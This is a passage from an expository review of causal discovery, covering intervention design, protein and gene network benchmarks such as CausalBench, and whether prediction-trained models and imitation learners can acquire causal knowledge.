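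The fourth experiment is needed because of variable 7. Its binary code is 111, so the first three experiments all randomize it and cannot detect an influence on it. Experiment 3, for instance, randomizes variable 7 but not variable 6. If 6 does not respond, either 6 causes 7 or the two are unconnected, and these cases can be distinguished by passive observation. The first three experiments would be enough for the other seven variables alone.

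The number of experiments therefore depends heavily on how many variables the experimenter can control at once. Eight variables take seven experiments if the experimenter controls one at a time, five if at most two, and four if there is no limit. For 1,000 variables, the worst case falls from 999 experiments when controlling one at a time to 10 with no limit.

These theorems assume that the graph has no cycles, that no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones, and that there is no selection bias. They also assume faithfulness, interventions that affect only their intended variables, and enough data for every independence test to give the right answer. The last assumption is especially hard to meet when the graph has many arrows because, as Eberhardt and colleagues point out, the tests then have to hold many variables fixed, which splits the data into small subsamples.

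Other assumptions can replace some of these. *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines, 2010) gives a method that can recover the causal relations even when there are feedback loops and hidden causes, if the equations are linear. The experiments must then test every pair of variables in both directions, according to *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (Elrefaev and Pan, 2024). For eight variables, five experiments are enough if the experimenter randomizes each variable in a different two of the five. Allowing for hidden causes and feedback therefore takes only one extra experiment here.

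### What observation saves

If every pair of variables is connected, observational data do not determine the direction of any arrow. Observing first therefore does not reduce the worst-case count of N − 1 experiments, if the observation counts as one. But most graphs have some unconnected pairs, and observing first can then make many of the experiments unnecessary.

Eberhardt conjectured that, once the observational equivalence class is known, the number of experiments needed depends only on the size of its largest clique, the largest group of variables that are all connected to one another. If the experimenter can set many variables at once and the clique has c members, log₂ c experiments, rounded up, should be enough, and in the worst case necessary. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) proved the conjecture in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*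 and gave an efficient algorithm for choosing which variables to set in each experiment.

In the X, Y and Z example, the largest clique is a pair, so one experiment is enough. The same is true of a row of any length. With nine variables in a row, the experimenter can randomize variables 2, 4, 6 and 8 together. Each arrow then has exactly one randomized end, so the experiment settles all eight directions.

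Eberhardt's paper also gives an example with a class of 12 graphs on five variables. The largest clique has three members, so two experiments are needed in the worst case. With luck, intervening on a single variable could identify the graph in the first experiment, but only for some choices of variable. One variable is connected to just one of the others, and intervening on it alone could not identify the graph, whichever of the 12 is true.

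The savings depend on identifying the observational class correctly, and with limited data an analyst may get it wrong. If the analyst then uses experiments only to add directions to the existing connections, any mistakes in those connections remain. In simulations, Hauser and Bühlmann obtained smaller errors by also using the experimental data to revise the connections.

Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical graphs. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies random graphs, with experiments on single variables chosen at random. It replaces ordinary faithfulness with the assumption that setting a variable detectably changes everything it affects and nothing else. This assumption allows for hidden common causes. In dense random graphs, the expected share of arrows that the method points the wrong way shrinks in inverse proportion to the number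 of variables. In sparse graphs, the share need not shrink to zero, but it varies less between graphs as they grow. The number of experiments still grows with the number of variables, because each variable has the same chance of being chosen.

That assumption about detectable changes can fail when effects cancel. Suppose X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two effects cancel. Setting X will not change Z, so the experiment would seem to confirm X → Y ← Z, the wrong graph that faithfulness suggests. Setting Y would reveal the mistake, because Z would change.

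### Hard and shift interventions

The experiments described so far are hard interventions, which override a variable's usual causes. *Interventions and Causal Inference*, by Eberhardt and Scheines, uses income to show how these differ from shift interventions. Assigning people incomes at random would be a hard intervention, but very expensive and unethical. Adding $10,000 a year to what people already earn is a shift intervention, because income still depends on education, family background and everything else that affected it before.

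In the three-variable example, adding 2 to Y has the same effect on the averages of X and Z as setting Y to 2. If the graph is X → Y → Z, the average of X stays at 0 and the average of Z rises to 1.0. But adding 2 to Y leaves X and Y correlated at 0.8, because X still influences Y, whereas setting Y would make them independent.

With one target per experiment, shifts need N − 1 experiments in the worst case, the same as hard interventions. With many targets at once, Eberhardt and Scheines proved that a single experiment is enough if there are no hidden common causes. Suppose the experimenter adds separate random amounts to X, Y and Z in every run and records them. If the graph is X → Y → Z, each unit added to X might raise Y by 0.8 and Z by 0.4 on average. Each unit added to Y would then raise Z by 0.5 without affecting X, and amounts added to Z would affect neither X nor Y. The experimenter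 can work out the whole graph from these effects, all measured in one set of runs. Randomizing all three variables with hard interventions would reveal nothing about the graph, because it would cut every arrow between them.

The saving comes from varying the shifts independently. Yang and colleagues proved that if observational data are available, interventions that change a variable's dependence on its causes without removing that dependence identify the same equivalence classes as hard interventions on the same targets. Adding the same three amounts in every run would therefore separate graphs no better, by this criterion, than a hard intervention on all three variables.

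Shifts have two drawbacks. Finding the graph takes more independence tests, which condition on more variables, so it requires larger samples. Shifts also leave hidden causes acting on the target. Suppose X affects Y with a weight of 0.3 and a hidden cause raises their correlation to 0.8. Among cases where the experimenter has added 2 to X, a regression of Y on X still has a slope of 0.8. But the average of Y is 0.6 higher than in cases without the shift, and dividing by 2 gives the correct effect of 0.3. This comparison works because the experimenter chose the shift without regard to the hidden cause, even though X still depends on that cause.

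This remedy does not always recover the graph. Eberhardt and Scheines found two graphs that differ by a single arrow, yet no independence test on data from shifts can distinguish them. Each graph has three variables, with a hidden common cause behind each pair of variables.

### Choosing the next experiment

A fixed design specifies all the experiments in advance, while an adaptive design uses each result to choose the next experiment. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2017), in *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments*, recommend a compromise, observing the system first and then planning all the experiments together. The experiments can then run in parallel. In a study of gene regulation in *E. coli*, for example, different cells have the same network, so researchers can intervene on different genes in different cells at the same time.

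Whether an adaptive or a fixed design is better depends on whether experiments or time are scarcer. Suppose an analyst knows that 99 variables form a row without colliders, and can set only one variable per experiment. An adaptive experimenter can set the middle variable, discard the half that cannot contain the source, and repeat, which never takes more than six experiments. A fixed design must set a variable on at least one end of every arrow to guarantee the answer, which takes 49 experiments. But if each experiment takes a month and the laboratory can run all 49 at once, the fixed design finishes in one month, while the adaptive design may take six.

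*Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) addresses the case where the budget is too small to find the whole graph. Its method chooses a fixed number of targets to determine the direction of as many arrows as possible, either on average or in the worst case. An experimenter can also repeat the procedure in batches, using the results of one batch to plan the next.

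Most graphs are more complicated than a row, so an adaptive experimenter needs a general way to compare possible experiments. A common method is to choose the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the graph. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (Zemplenyi and Miller, 2021) compares this to the game of Twenty Questions. A good question divides the remaining possibilities into groups of roughly equal probability, so any answer eliminates many of them.

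If the three original graphs and the model with the hidden cause H are all equally likely, setting Y is a better first experiment than setting X. Setting Y identifies the true model unless it is X → Y → Z or the hidden-cause model, which would give the same result. Setting X leaves three models possible unless X causes Y.

Now suppose earlier work has given X → Y → Z and the hidden-cause model a probability of 45% each, and the other two 5% each. Setting Y would probably just confirm that one of the two likely models is true, and we still wouldn't know which. Setting X would distinguish between them, so it becomes the better choice.

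Zemplenyi and Miller turn this into a procedure. They start with observational data and sample many graphs, each in proportion to its probability given the data. For each possible experiment, they group the sampled graphs by a feature the experiment would reveal, such as which variables respond. They choose the experiment that spreads the graphs most evenly over the most groups, run it, update the probabilities and repeat. The method avoids simulating every possible dataset, but it scores each experiment as if there would be unlimited measurements of its outcome.

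In a test on a simulated network of ten variables, the procedure used 1,000 observational measurements followed by six experiments of 1,000 measurements each. Across 50 simulations, it needed far fewer experiments than random selection did to come within a given distance of the true graph. Five different ways of sorting the graphs performed about equally well.

An experimenter may not need the whole graph. The method can be adapted to a narrower question, such as whether one variable affects another at all. For someone who wants a particular outcome, Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models*, search for the intervention that brings the system's averages closest to a target. Their theoretical guarantees cover linear models whose graph is already known, so the experiments are needed to learn how strong the effects are.

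### Experiments that are impossible, imprecise or too small

Sometimes an experimenter cannot set the most informative variable. Suppose that in the three-variable example, the experimenter can set X and Z but not Y. If setting X moves Y, the graph is X → Y → Z, and if setting Z moves Y, it is X ← Y ← Z. If neither moves Y, only X ← Y → Z remains of the three. But the hidden-cause model would give the same result, so the experimenter has to assume that there are no hidden causes. An experiment on Y would distinguish these two models without that assumption.

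Even when every variable can be set, the plan with the fewest experiments may not be the cheapest. Randomizing four genes at once may cost more than four separate experiments, or kill the cell. Elrefaev and Pan let the experimenter assign a cost to each possible intervention and search for the cheapest combination that still identifies the graph. This search becomes very hard with many variables, so large problems need approximate solutions.

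Imprecise interventions are a more serious problem because they can make an agent confident in the wrong graph. Suppose the true graph is X ← Y ← Z, and a drug meant to set Y to 2 also acts directly on Z and raises its average to 1.0. The average of X rises to 1.6. If the graph were X ← Y → Z, setting Y to 2 without directly affecting Z would produce the same averages, so more measurements would not correct the mistake. Eberhardt and Scheines call such interventions "fat-hand" and exclude them from their theorems. An intervention can also be weaker than intended. Yang and colleagues note that a method for deleting genes may work in only some of the cells it is applied to.

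Weak interventions and small samples make it hard to interpret a result of no change. If the experimenter could set Y only to 0.2 instead of 2, the expected changes in X and Z would be 0.16 and 0.1, and the experiment would need about 2,500 measurements to be as reliable as it was with 25. With only 25, the experimenter might easily conclude that Y affects nothing. The theorems on the number of experiments do not cover this problem, and Elrefaev and Pan list sample size and intervention strength among the design questions that remain largely open.

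## Protein and gene networks: what interventional data added in practice

Biologists can test these ideas on living cells because they can measure many molecules in each of thousands of cells, with and without interventions. In a network of 11 signalling molecules, interventional data (measurements taken under an intervention) seemed to help greatly. In networks of hundreds of genes, the first large comparison found that algorithms that used such data did no better than those that didn't, although this is less true of newer methods.

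### Eleven molecules in immune cells

In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) studied human T cells, a type of white blood cell. Signals travel through these cells when one protein activates another, often by adding a phosphate group to it. The researchers stimulated the cells, stopped all reactions after 15 minutes, and measured nine phosphorylated proteins and two lipids in each cell.

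They did this under nine conditions. Two used only general stimulants that switch T cells on and supplied the observational data. The other seven each added or substituted a chemical with a more specific target. Five of these chemicals were inhibitors, such as U0126, which blocks the protein Mek, and two were activators, one for the protein PKC and one for PKA.

The algorithm changed one arrow at a time, searching for graphs that fit the data well without too many arrows. The researchers averaged 500 high-scoring graphs and kept the 17 arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them. Fifteen matched well-established connections, though one of these pointed the wrong way, and the other two had some support in the literature. The graph missed three established connections. Seventeen arrows drawn at random would have matched about three of the 18 established connections.

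None of the chemicals targeted Raf, but the graph still included the correct arrow from Raf to Mek because the rest of the graph constrained its direction. The graph also implied that inhibiting the protein Erk would affect Akt but not PKA, even though Erk and PKA were correlated. To test this, the researchers suppressed one form of Erk in a new experiment. Akt phosphorylation fell, and PKA did not detectably change. Suppressing the other form had no effect on Akt. The graph could not have predicted this difference because the original measurements combined the two forms.

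When Sachs and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,200 observational cells alone, it found only ten connections and could not give any of them a direction. Eight had support in the literature, and ten others were missing. The lack of directions is expected from the theory of equivalence classes. The missing connections are harder to interpret because the full dataset had 5,400 cells, and cutting it to 420 while keeping the interventions also made the graph much worse.

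*Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data*, a later reanalysis, held the number of cells fixed. It compared two observational sets of 600 cells with one observational set and one set treated with the Akt inhibitor, and found more of the known connections when the treated cells were included. The benefit was less consistent in *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for causal discovery methods. Replacing 200 observational rows with interventional ones modestly improved some methods, while others improved on either F1 or structural Hamming distance but got worse on the other metric.

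### Why the reference graph is disputed

Researchers still test new algorithms on the T-cell data, but they don't all use the same reference graph. The reference graph has 20 arrows in *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* and 18 in *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data*. These totals match the original paper's count with and without the two less established arrows. If those two arrows are the difference, the 2005 graph has an F1 of 0.80 and a structural Hamming distance of 6 against the 18-arrow graph, and 0.86 and 4 against the 20-arrow graph, which counts two of the algorithm's own proposals as true.

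Researchers also disagree about which cells are observational. *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* counts 1,800 cells, while *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* uses only 854 and calls the 85% threshold arbitrary.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows the true graph for these cells. The literature combines findings from many kinds of cell, and the support for the two less established arrows came from rat heart cells and colon cancer cells. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* also lists doubts about how specific the chemicals were, possible feedback loops and hidden common causes, and mismatches between the accepted network and the data. Sachs and colleagues thought feedback probably explained the three missing arrows, because their algorithm did not allow cycles.

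Some of the chemicals also fit the definition of do(X = x) poorly. U0126 stops Mek from activating Erk, but the recorded variable is whether Mek itself carries phosphate groups. The drug can block Mek's effect without setting that variable. An algorithm that treats the drug as an ordinary intervention on Mek may draw the wrong arrows, no matter how many cells are measured.

### Scoring a gene network without knowing the true graph

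Gene networks are much larger. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use CRISPR gene editing to alter a chosen gene in each cell, then count the RNA molecules the cell's genes have produced. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) describes CausalBench, a set of tests built on two Perturb-seq datasets, one from the leukaemia cell line K562 and the other from the retinal cell line RPE1.

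Each dataset has about 163,000 cells, including roughly 11,000 in which no gene was targeted. The interventions are knockdowns, which reduce a gene's activity without removing the gene. They cover 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1, averaging about 240 and 390 cells per gene. The benchmark holds out a fifth of the cells for scoring.

Since the true graph is unknown, the main scores use these held-out cells. For every proposed arrow from gene A to gene B, the benchmark compares B's activity in cells where A was knocked down with its activity in untreated cells. The difference is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one distribution would have to move to become the other. A high mean distance across the proposed arrows indicates that they correspond to strong effects.

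A method could score well by proposing only a few obvious arrows, so the benchmark also estimates a false omission rate. It samples pairs of genes, A and B, with no path from A to B in the proposed graph, and calculates how often knocking down A still changes B significantly. A lower rate is better, but even a perfect graph would score about 5%, because the test uses a 5% significance level.

Neither score can distinguish a direct effect from an indirect one. If the true graph is X → Y → Z, knocking down X changes Z, so a method gets credit for the false arrow X → Z. The benchmark therefore also compares the proposed arrows with biological databases, after removing database links that the knockdowns did not confirm. But those links have no direction, so they cannot show whether interventions helped orient the arrows.

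### The original result and the challenge that followed

The first version of the benchmark, *CausalBench* (2022), reported that methods using interventional data did not outperform methods using only observational data. The clearest comparison is between greedy equivalence search (GES), which searches for the best-scoring observational equivalence class, and GIES, Hauser and Bühlmann's extension of it to interventional data. The table gives the published K562 results for these and some other methods.

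| Method | Uses interventions | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omission rate | F1 against databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | No | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.013 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.023 |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.175 |
| Mean Difference, 1,000 arrows | Yes | 0.590 | 0.169 | 0.039 |
| Mean Difference, 5,000 arrows | Yes | 0.442 | 0.134 | 0.168 |
| Guanlab, 5,000 arrows | Yes | 0.386 | 0.142 | 0.223 |

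GIES and GES are almost the same on the first two scores, and both agree very little with the databases. GRNBoost, which ranks genes by how well they predict one another, has the lowest false omission rate in the table.

Mean Difference and Guanlab came from a 2023 competition to make better use of the interventions (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023, *The CausalBench challenge*). For each pair of genes, A and B, Mean Difference calculates how much B's average activity changes when A is knocked down, then proposes the pairs with the largest changes. Guanlab trains a classifier on features such as the average activity of both genes with and without the knockdown.

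The abstract of the 2025 paper still states that methods using interventional information do not outperform those that don't. Its results section attributes that finding to an earlier version of the benchmark, and the competition's methods now lead the rankings. The finding therefore no longer holds for interventional methods in general, though it still largely applies to older causal discovery algorithms such as GIES.

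However, Mean Difference's success is weak evidence that anyone has recovered the causal graph. The method ranks pairs by almost the same quantity the benchmark measures, so its score mainly shows that large effects recur in new cells given the same knockdown. On the databases, the version with 5,000 arrows did slightly worse than GRNBoost in K562 but much better in RPE1, with an F1 of 0.240 against 0.069.

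Mean Difference also cannot infer arrows out of a gene that nobody has knocked down. *The CausalBench challenge* reports that the leading methods extrapolate poorly to such genes. Predictions from neural networks trained on earlier perturbations are a possible substitute for the missing experiments. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang gave predictions from four such networks to causal discovery algorithms. Three did not significantly outperform a regression trained only on untreated cells, and the best reached an F1 of 0.462.

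### Separating direct from indirect effects

In principle, data from knocking down every gene contain the information that Mean Difference leaves out. In the three-variable example, if the graph is X → Y → Z, the path through Y accounts for all of X's effect on Z (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so no effect is left to attribute to a direct arrow from X to Z.

Han, Vo and Brown (2025), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, apply the same reasoning to hundreds of genes. Let G be the matrix of direct effects and R the matrix of total effects, with ones on its diagonal. If the equations are linear, then

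R = (I − G)⁻¹, so G = I − R⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. They treat knockdowns as shift interventions, for which a comparison of averages gives the total effects despite hidden common causes, provided that cells receive their knockdowns at random.

Experimenters, however, have only estimates of R. Han and colleagues cite an average of 141 cells per gene in the Perturb-seq experiment. At that sample size, the standard error of a gene's average activity is about 0.08 standard deviations, so a test at the 5% level will usually miss a change of less than about 0.16. The 622 genes in K562 also form 386,262 ordered pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 19,000 false positives even if no gene affected any other. Inverting the matrix then combines the errors in many estimates. Han and colleagues therefore calculate a probability for each arrow instead of committing to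 one graph, and check whether the probable arrows recur in a separate experiment.

### What the data lack and what the methods miss

A poor result on real cells could mean that the data do not contain the answer or that the method did not extract it. Simulations can help distinguish these because the true graph is known and several methods can be run on the same data. In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) simulated networks in which they knocked down every gene in turn, and scored the results with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision.

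As the theory predicts, the interventional methods worked well with ten genes and no measurement noise. AVICI, a neural network trained in advance on simulated causal systems, scored 0.92. DCDI, which fits a neural-network model of the causal system, scored 0.90, and GIES scored 0.76. GRNBoost2, which makes no explicit use of the interventions, scored 0.53 and often reversed the causal arrows.

They then added realistic noise, with random counts and missing readings. In the ten-gene networks, DCDI and AVICI did much worse, but GIES still found 92% of the true arrows, and 75% of the arrows it proposed were correct. The noisy data therefore still contained enough information to recover most of the network, but DCDI and AVICI failed to extract it. With 40 genes and the same kinds of noise, Mean Difference did best, but no method came close to recovering the whole graph, and we cannot tell from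 the simulation whether the noise had destroyed the information or a better method could have found it.

Some causal discovery algorithms scale poorly. DCDI needed about 2,800 cells to become competitive on ten genes and 4,400 on 40, and it did not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. In CausalBench, Chevalley and colleagues had to divide the genes into smaller groups for the algorithms that could not handle them all, then combine the resulting graphs. A gene outside a group can then act as a hidden common cause of genes inside it, even though the experiment measured that gene.

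Faster algorithms remove this obstacle. *PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that handles thousands of variables and runs up to a hundred times faster than some earlier methods. But it still assumes that the graph has no cycles and that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones.

Algorithms that assume no cycles can also discard information from the experiments. If genes A and B regulate each other, knocking down either one changes the other, but such an algorithm has to leave out one of the two arrows. Chevalley and colleagues suggest that Mean Difference and Guanlab may do better partly because they permit feedback and depend less on having measured every common cause.

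The data can also limit these methods. Sprengel and Velten tested them on a CRISPR experiment with melanoma cells, in which the number of cells per targeted gene ranged from 3 to 435. With three cells, the standard error of an average is almost 0.6 standard deviations, so an algorithm can reliably detect only very large effects from that intervention alone. On all 221 genes that passed quality control, the two most similar graphs shared only 4.8% of the arrows that appeared in either, so at most one of the methods could have been close to the truth.

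More cells would reduce the sampling error but not the error from a fat-hand intervention, such as a CRISPR guide aimed at A that also suppresses C. Han and colleagues assume that such off-target effects are minimal, which an experimenter could check by using a different guide for the same gene. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) notes that hidden cell states can also create false connections by influencing many genes at once. Random assignment prevents this error when comparing averages, but not when an algorithm also relies on correlations between genes within the treated cells.

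Filtering the cells can weaken even that protection. Chevalley and colleagues discard treated cells in which the targeted gene remained too active, to study only successful knockdowns. But a gene may be less active in some cells for reasons unrelated to the knockdown, and those cells are more likely to pass the filter. The remaining cells may differ from the untreated ones in other ways, much as the women who kept taking their hormone tablets may have differed from those who stopped.

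## What models trained only to predict can learn about causes

Researchers designed the algorithms in the gene studies to look for causes. Most machine learning systems have the simpler objective of predicting one part of their training data from the rest. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. Judea Pearl has argued that such training cannot teach a system what an intervention would do, however much data it uses.

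### Pearl's charge

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, bases this argument on the three layers of the causal hierarchy. A shop's sales records belong to the first layer, observation, so they do not show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices.

Pearl argues that a system that optimizes any property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays on the first layer of the causal hierarchy. Some researchers object that deep learning differs from curve fitting because it is designed to avoid overfitting, not just to maximize fit. Pearl replies that the choice of objective makes no difference. *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (Quanta Magazine, 2018) quotes him as saying, "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting."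 He added that he was impressed by how many problems curve fitting had solved, and asked whether a robot scientist could plan an experiment and answer an open question.

The causal hierarchy theorem supports Pearl as long as the data are observational, but a system can also learn to predict records of experiments. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) argue that learners facing hidden confounders need either expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. Language models train on human writing, which includes a great deal about both.

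### Causal facts in text

Pearl accepted much of this reply after trying ChatGPT. In Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview for a statisticians' magazine, he describes giving it a problem about a firing squad. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the second rifleman's shot would still have killed him. Pearl said he had not considered that text might itself contain causal information, so his restrictions no longer held for systems trained on text. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model, and that a user would have to start the prompting again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

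A related objection is that language models are "causal parrots", a phrase Zečević, Willig and colleagues introduced in 2023. They argued that these models learn correlations between statements about causes and then repeat those statements, so we shouldn't expect the models to generalize. A model trained on text stating that smoking causes cancer can answer questions about smoking without being able to investigate anything new.

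Recited facts can still be true and useful, and most people know about smoking and cancer only from what others told them. The objection is stronger for a system nobody has written about, such as the simulated crystal in CausaLab. An agent cannot recall that system's causal graph, so it needs a strategy for finding the graph. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a commentary on the interview, suggests that imitation can teach strategies too, if the data record what people knew, what they decided, what they did and what happened next.

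### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system could learn to experiment just by predicting an expert's actions. Each episode used a new causal graph on five variables, A to E, with new weights and noise. In the first phase, the expert, a program, set each variable once, to 4 or −4, and observed how all the variables responded. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best single intervention. The learner never acted during training. It received the expert's observations and learned to predict the expert's next action, a method called behavioral cloning.

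The researchers excluded any effect of D on E, direct or indirect, from the 1,277 training graphs. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D, so the best variable to set was sometimes D itself and sometimes a variable that affected E through D. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so it could not automatically apply what it had learned about one pair of variables to another.

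When allowed to act, the learner ran its own experiments on these graphs and then earned nearly the highest possible reward. It also made the best choice more often than four simpler rules did. One rule was to repeat the action that had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and another was to choose the variable that had moved the goal the most, reversing the sign if necessary. The other two used regressions.

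This was possible because the learner could discover from its own experiments that D affects E. Training only had to supply a rule for using the results. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing, performance fell sharply, although observation was better than nothing. The learner also needed varied training. With 428 training graphs it generalized less well, and with 195 it did poorly and overfitted.

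In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The learner experimented only on those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

The learner was passive, but its data were interventional because the expert had set the variables and the records included the results. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Their result is therefore compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, but it contradicts the further claim that a system trained only to predict cannot get beyond the first layer.

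However, the experiment did not require everything a causal model makes possible. In the second phase, the learner could take only actions it had already tried, or their opposites, and it never had to predict the effect of setting two variables at once. Pearl gives that as an example of what reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards of its own actions, cannot do without a causal model. The graphs were also small and had no cycles.

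Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each game, one feature (color, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The model could change a feature of one object, making it different from the others, and see whether choosing that object earned a reward. After three such experiments, it had to pick from three new objects, each unique in a different way. Its prompt contained four example games in which only two of the features determined the reward. Chinchilla could still succeed when the third feature did, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

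Explanations can supply information that the other data lack. In another experiment, the rewarded object always had a unique color, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't indicate which feature mattered. Learners that also had to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by whichever feature the explanations had described.

### The brake light

Imitating an expert can also teach a system the wrong cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts the driver's action very well. The network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light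 is off until somebody brakes. An identical network trained on images without the dashboard drives well.

The light and the driver's next action share causes from a moment earlier, including the hazard that made the driver brake. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake. Ordinary validation does not reveal the mistake of treating the light as a cause of braking, because held-out recordings of the same driver contain the same correlation.

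De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated control tasks and video games by showing the network the expert's previous action. In the game Pong, this network predicted held-out expert actions better than a network without that information, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier test in a realistic driving simulator, where networks that saw the car's recent path made better predictions but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions as networks that did not see it.

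To correct the mistake, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. Each subset of visible inputs represents a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. The network then played episodes with different inputs hidden, and a regression estimated how much each input helped or harmed the total reward. Hiding inputs intervened on the network's own policy, and the environment supplied the results. In two simple control tasks, the method found the true causes and, after tens of episodes, performed almost as well as a network without the misleading input. A rival imitation method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on one task.

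Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also helped in those two tasks, but not in the video games. The method works best if each input represents a separate feature of the world, and de Haan and colleagues tested it only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

Causal confusion is still an open problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later cases, including driving systems that see the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. So far, each case has needed its own fix or repeated, expensive queries to an expert. Some researchers attribute these failures to a change in the distribution of situations rather than to causal confusion, but the practical problem is the same.

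Lampinen and colleagues' learner avoided this problem because its experiments gave it the information the expert's final choice depended on. Recordings of ordinary driving also contain actions, but the driver is responding to the road instead of testing what the brake light does. Whether imitation works depends on which actions the data record and why the expert took them.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

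Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from the opposite end. They assume that an agent copes well with changes to its environment, whatever its training, and ask what it must have learned. Their theorems measure performance by regret, the difference between the agent's expected reward and the highest possible expected reward. There are three main conditions:

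- The agent's decision affects its reward but does not affect the environment. Classifying an image meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
- Some changes to the environment change which decision is best.
- The agent has low regret after any local intervention on any environment variable, including hidden ones, and after any random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable using only its own value, for example by setting it to a constant or adding 2. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

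If the agent always decides optimally, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its reward. The exceptions need finely tuned parameters, such as a variable that changes the reward's variance but never its average. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its decisions identify an approximate model, which may omit weak arrows. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

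An observer can infer a causal effect from an agent's bets. Suppose the agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1 and wins one dollar if it is right. When somebody sets X to 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.8, but the observer sees only the bets and does not know this. The observer describes a lottery to the agent in which somebody will set X to 1 with probability q and will otherwise set Y to 0. The chance that Y is 1 is then 0.8q, so an optimal agent switches its bet from 0 to 1 when q passes 0.625, where that chance reaches 0.5. The observer divides 0.5 by 0.625 and recovers 0.8. A similar lottery that sets X to 0 gives the probability that Y is 1 in that case, and if the two probabilities differ, X affects Y.

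If the agent's regret can be as high as five cents, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer's estimate will be between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt's proof applies the same idea to whole graphs by mixing interventions and finding the points where the best decision changes.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model. It does not show that the agent stores a graph or could describe one, or that training on prediction produces an agent with such a policy. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. If the data contain only recorded features and labels, and nothing is known about the equations or noise, the agent cannot tell whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. In that case, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every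 intervention on the features or labels.

This supports Pearl's view that robust behavior requires causal knowledge, but doesn't show where that knowledge comes from. The third condition is very demanding, and an agent that handles fewer changes may have learned only part of the graph. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up, suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. For example, it proves that an agent can maximize its immediate reward without learning how its actions change the state of the world.

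### Reasoning from a list of correlations

Corr2Cause, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether language models can reason about causal graphs without relying on familiar facts. Each question lists which variables, with names like A and B, are correlated and which are conditionally independent, then states a causal claim. The correct answer is yes only if the claim is true in every causal graph that fits the list.

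Suppose that X, Y and Z are all correlated in the list, and that X and Z are independent given Y. The claim that Y directly affects Z is true in X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z but false in X ← Y ← Z, so the correct answer is no. If X and Z were instead independent but became dependent given Y, the only possible graph would be X → Y ← Z, and the claim that X directly affects Y would be correct. These questions test deduction from independences, as in the PC algorithm, and don't require an experiment. A model that answers them all correctly still cannot tell which of several equivalent graphs is the true one.

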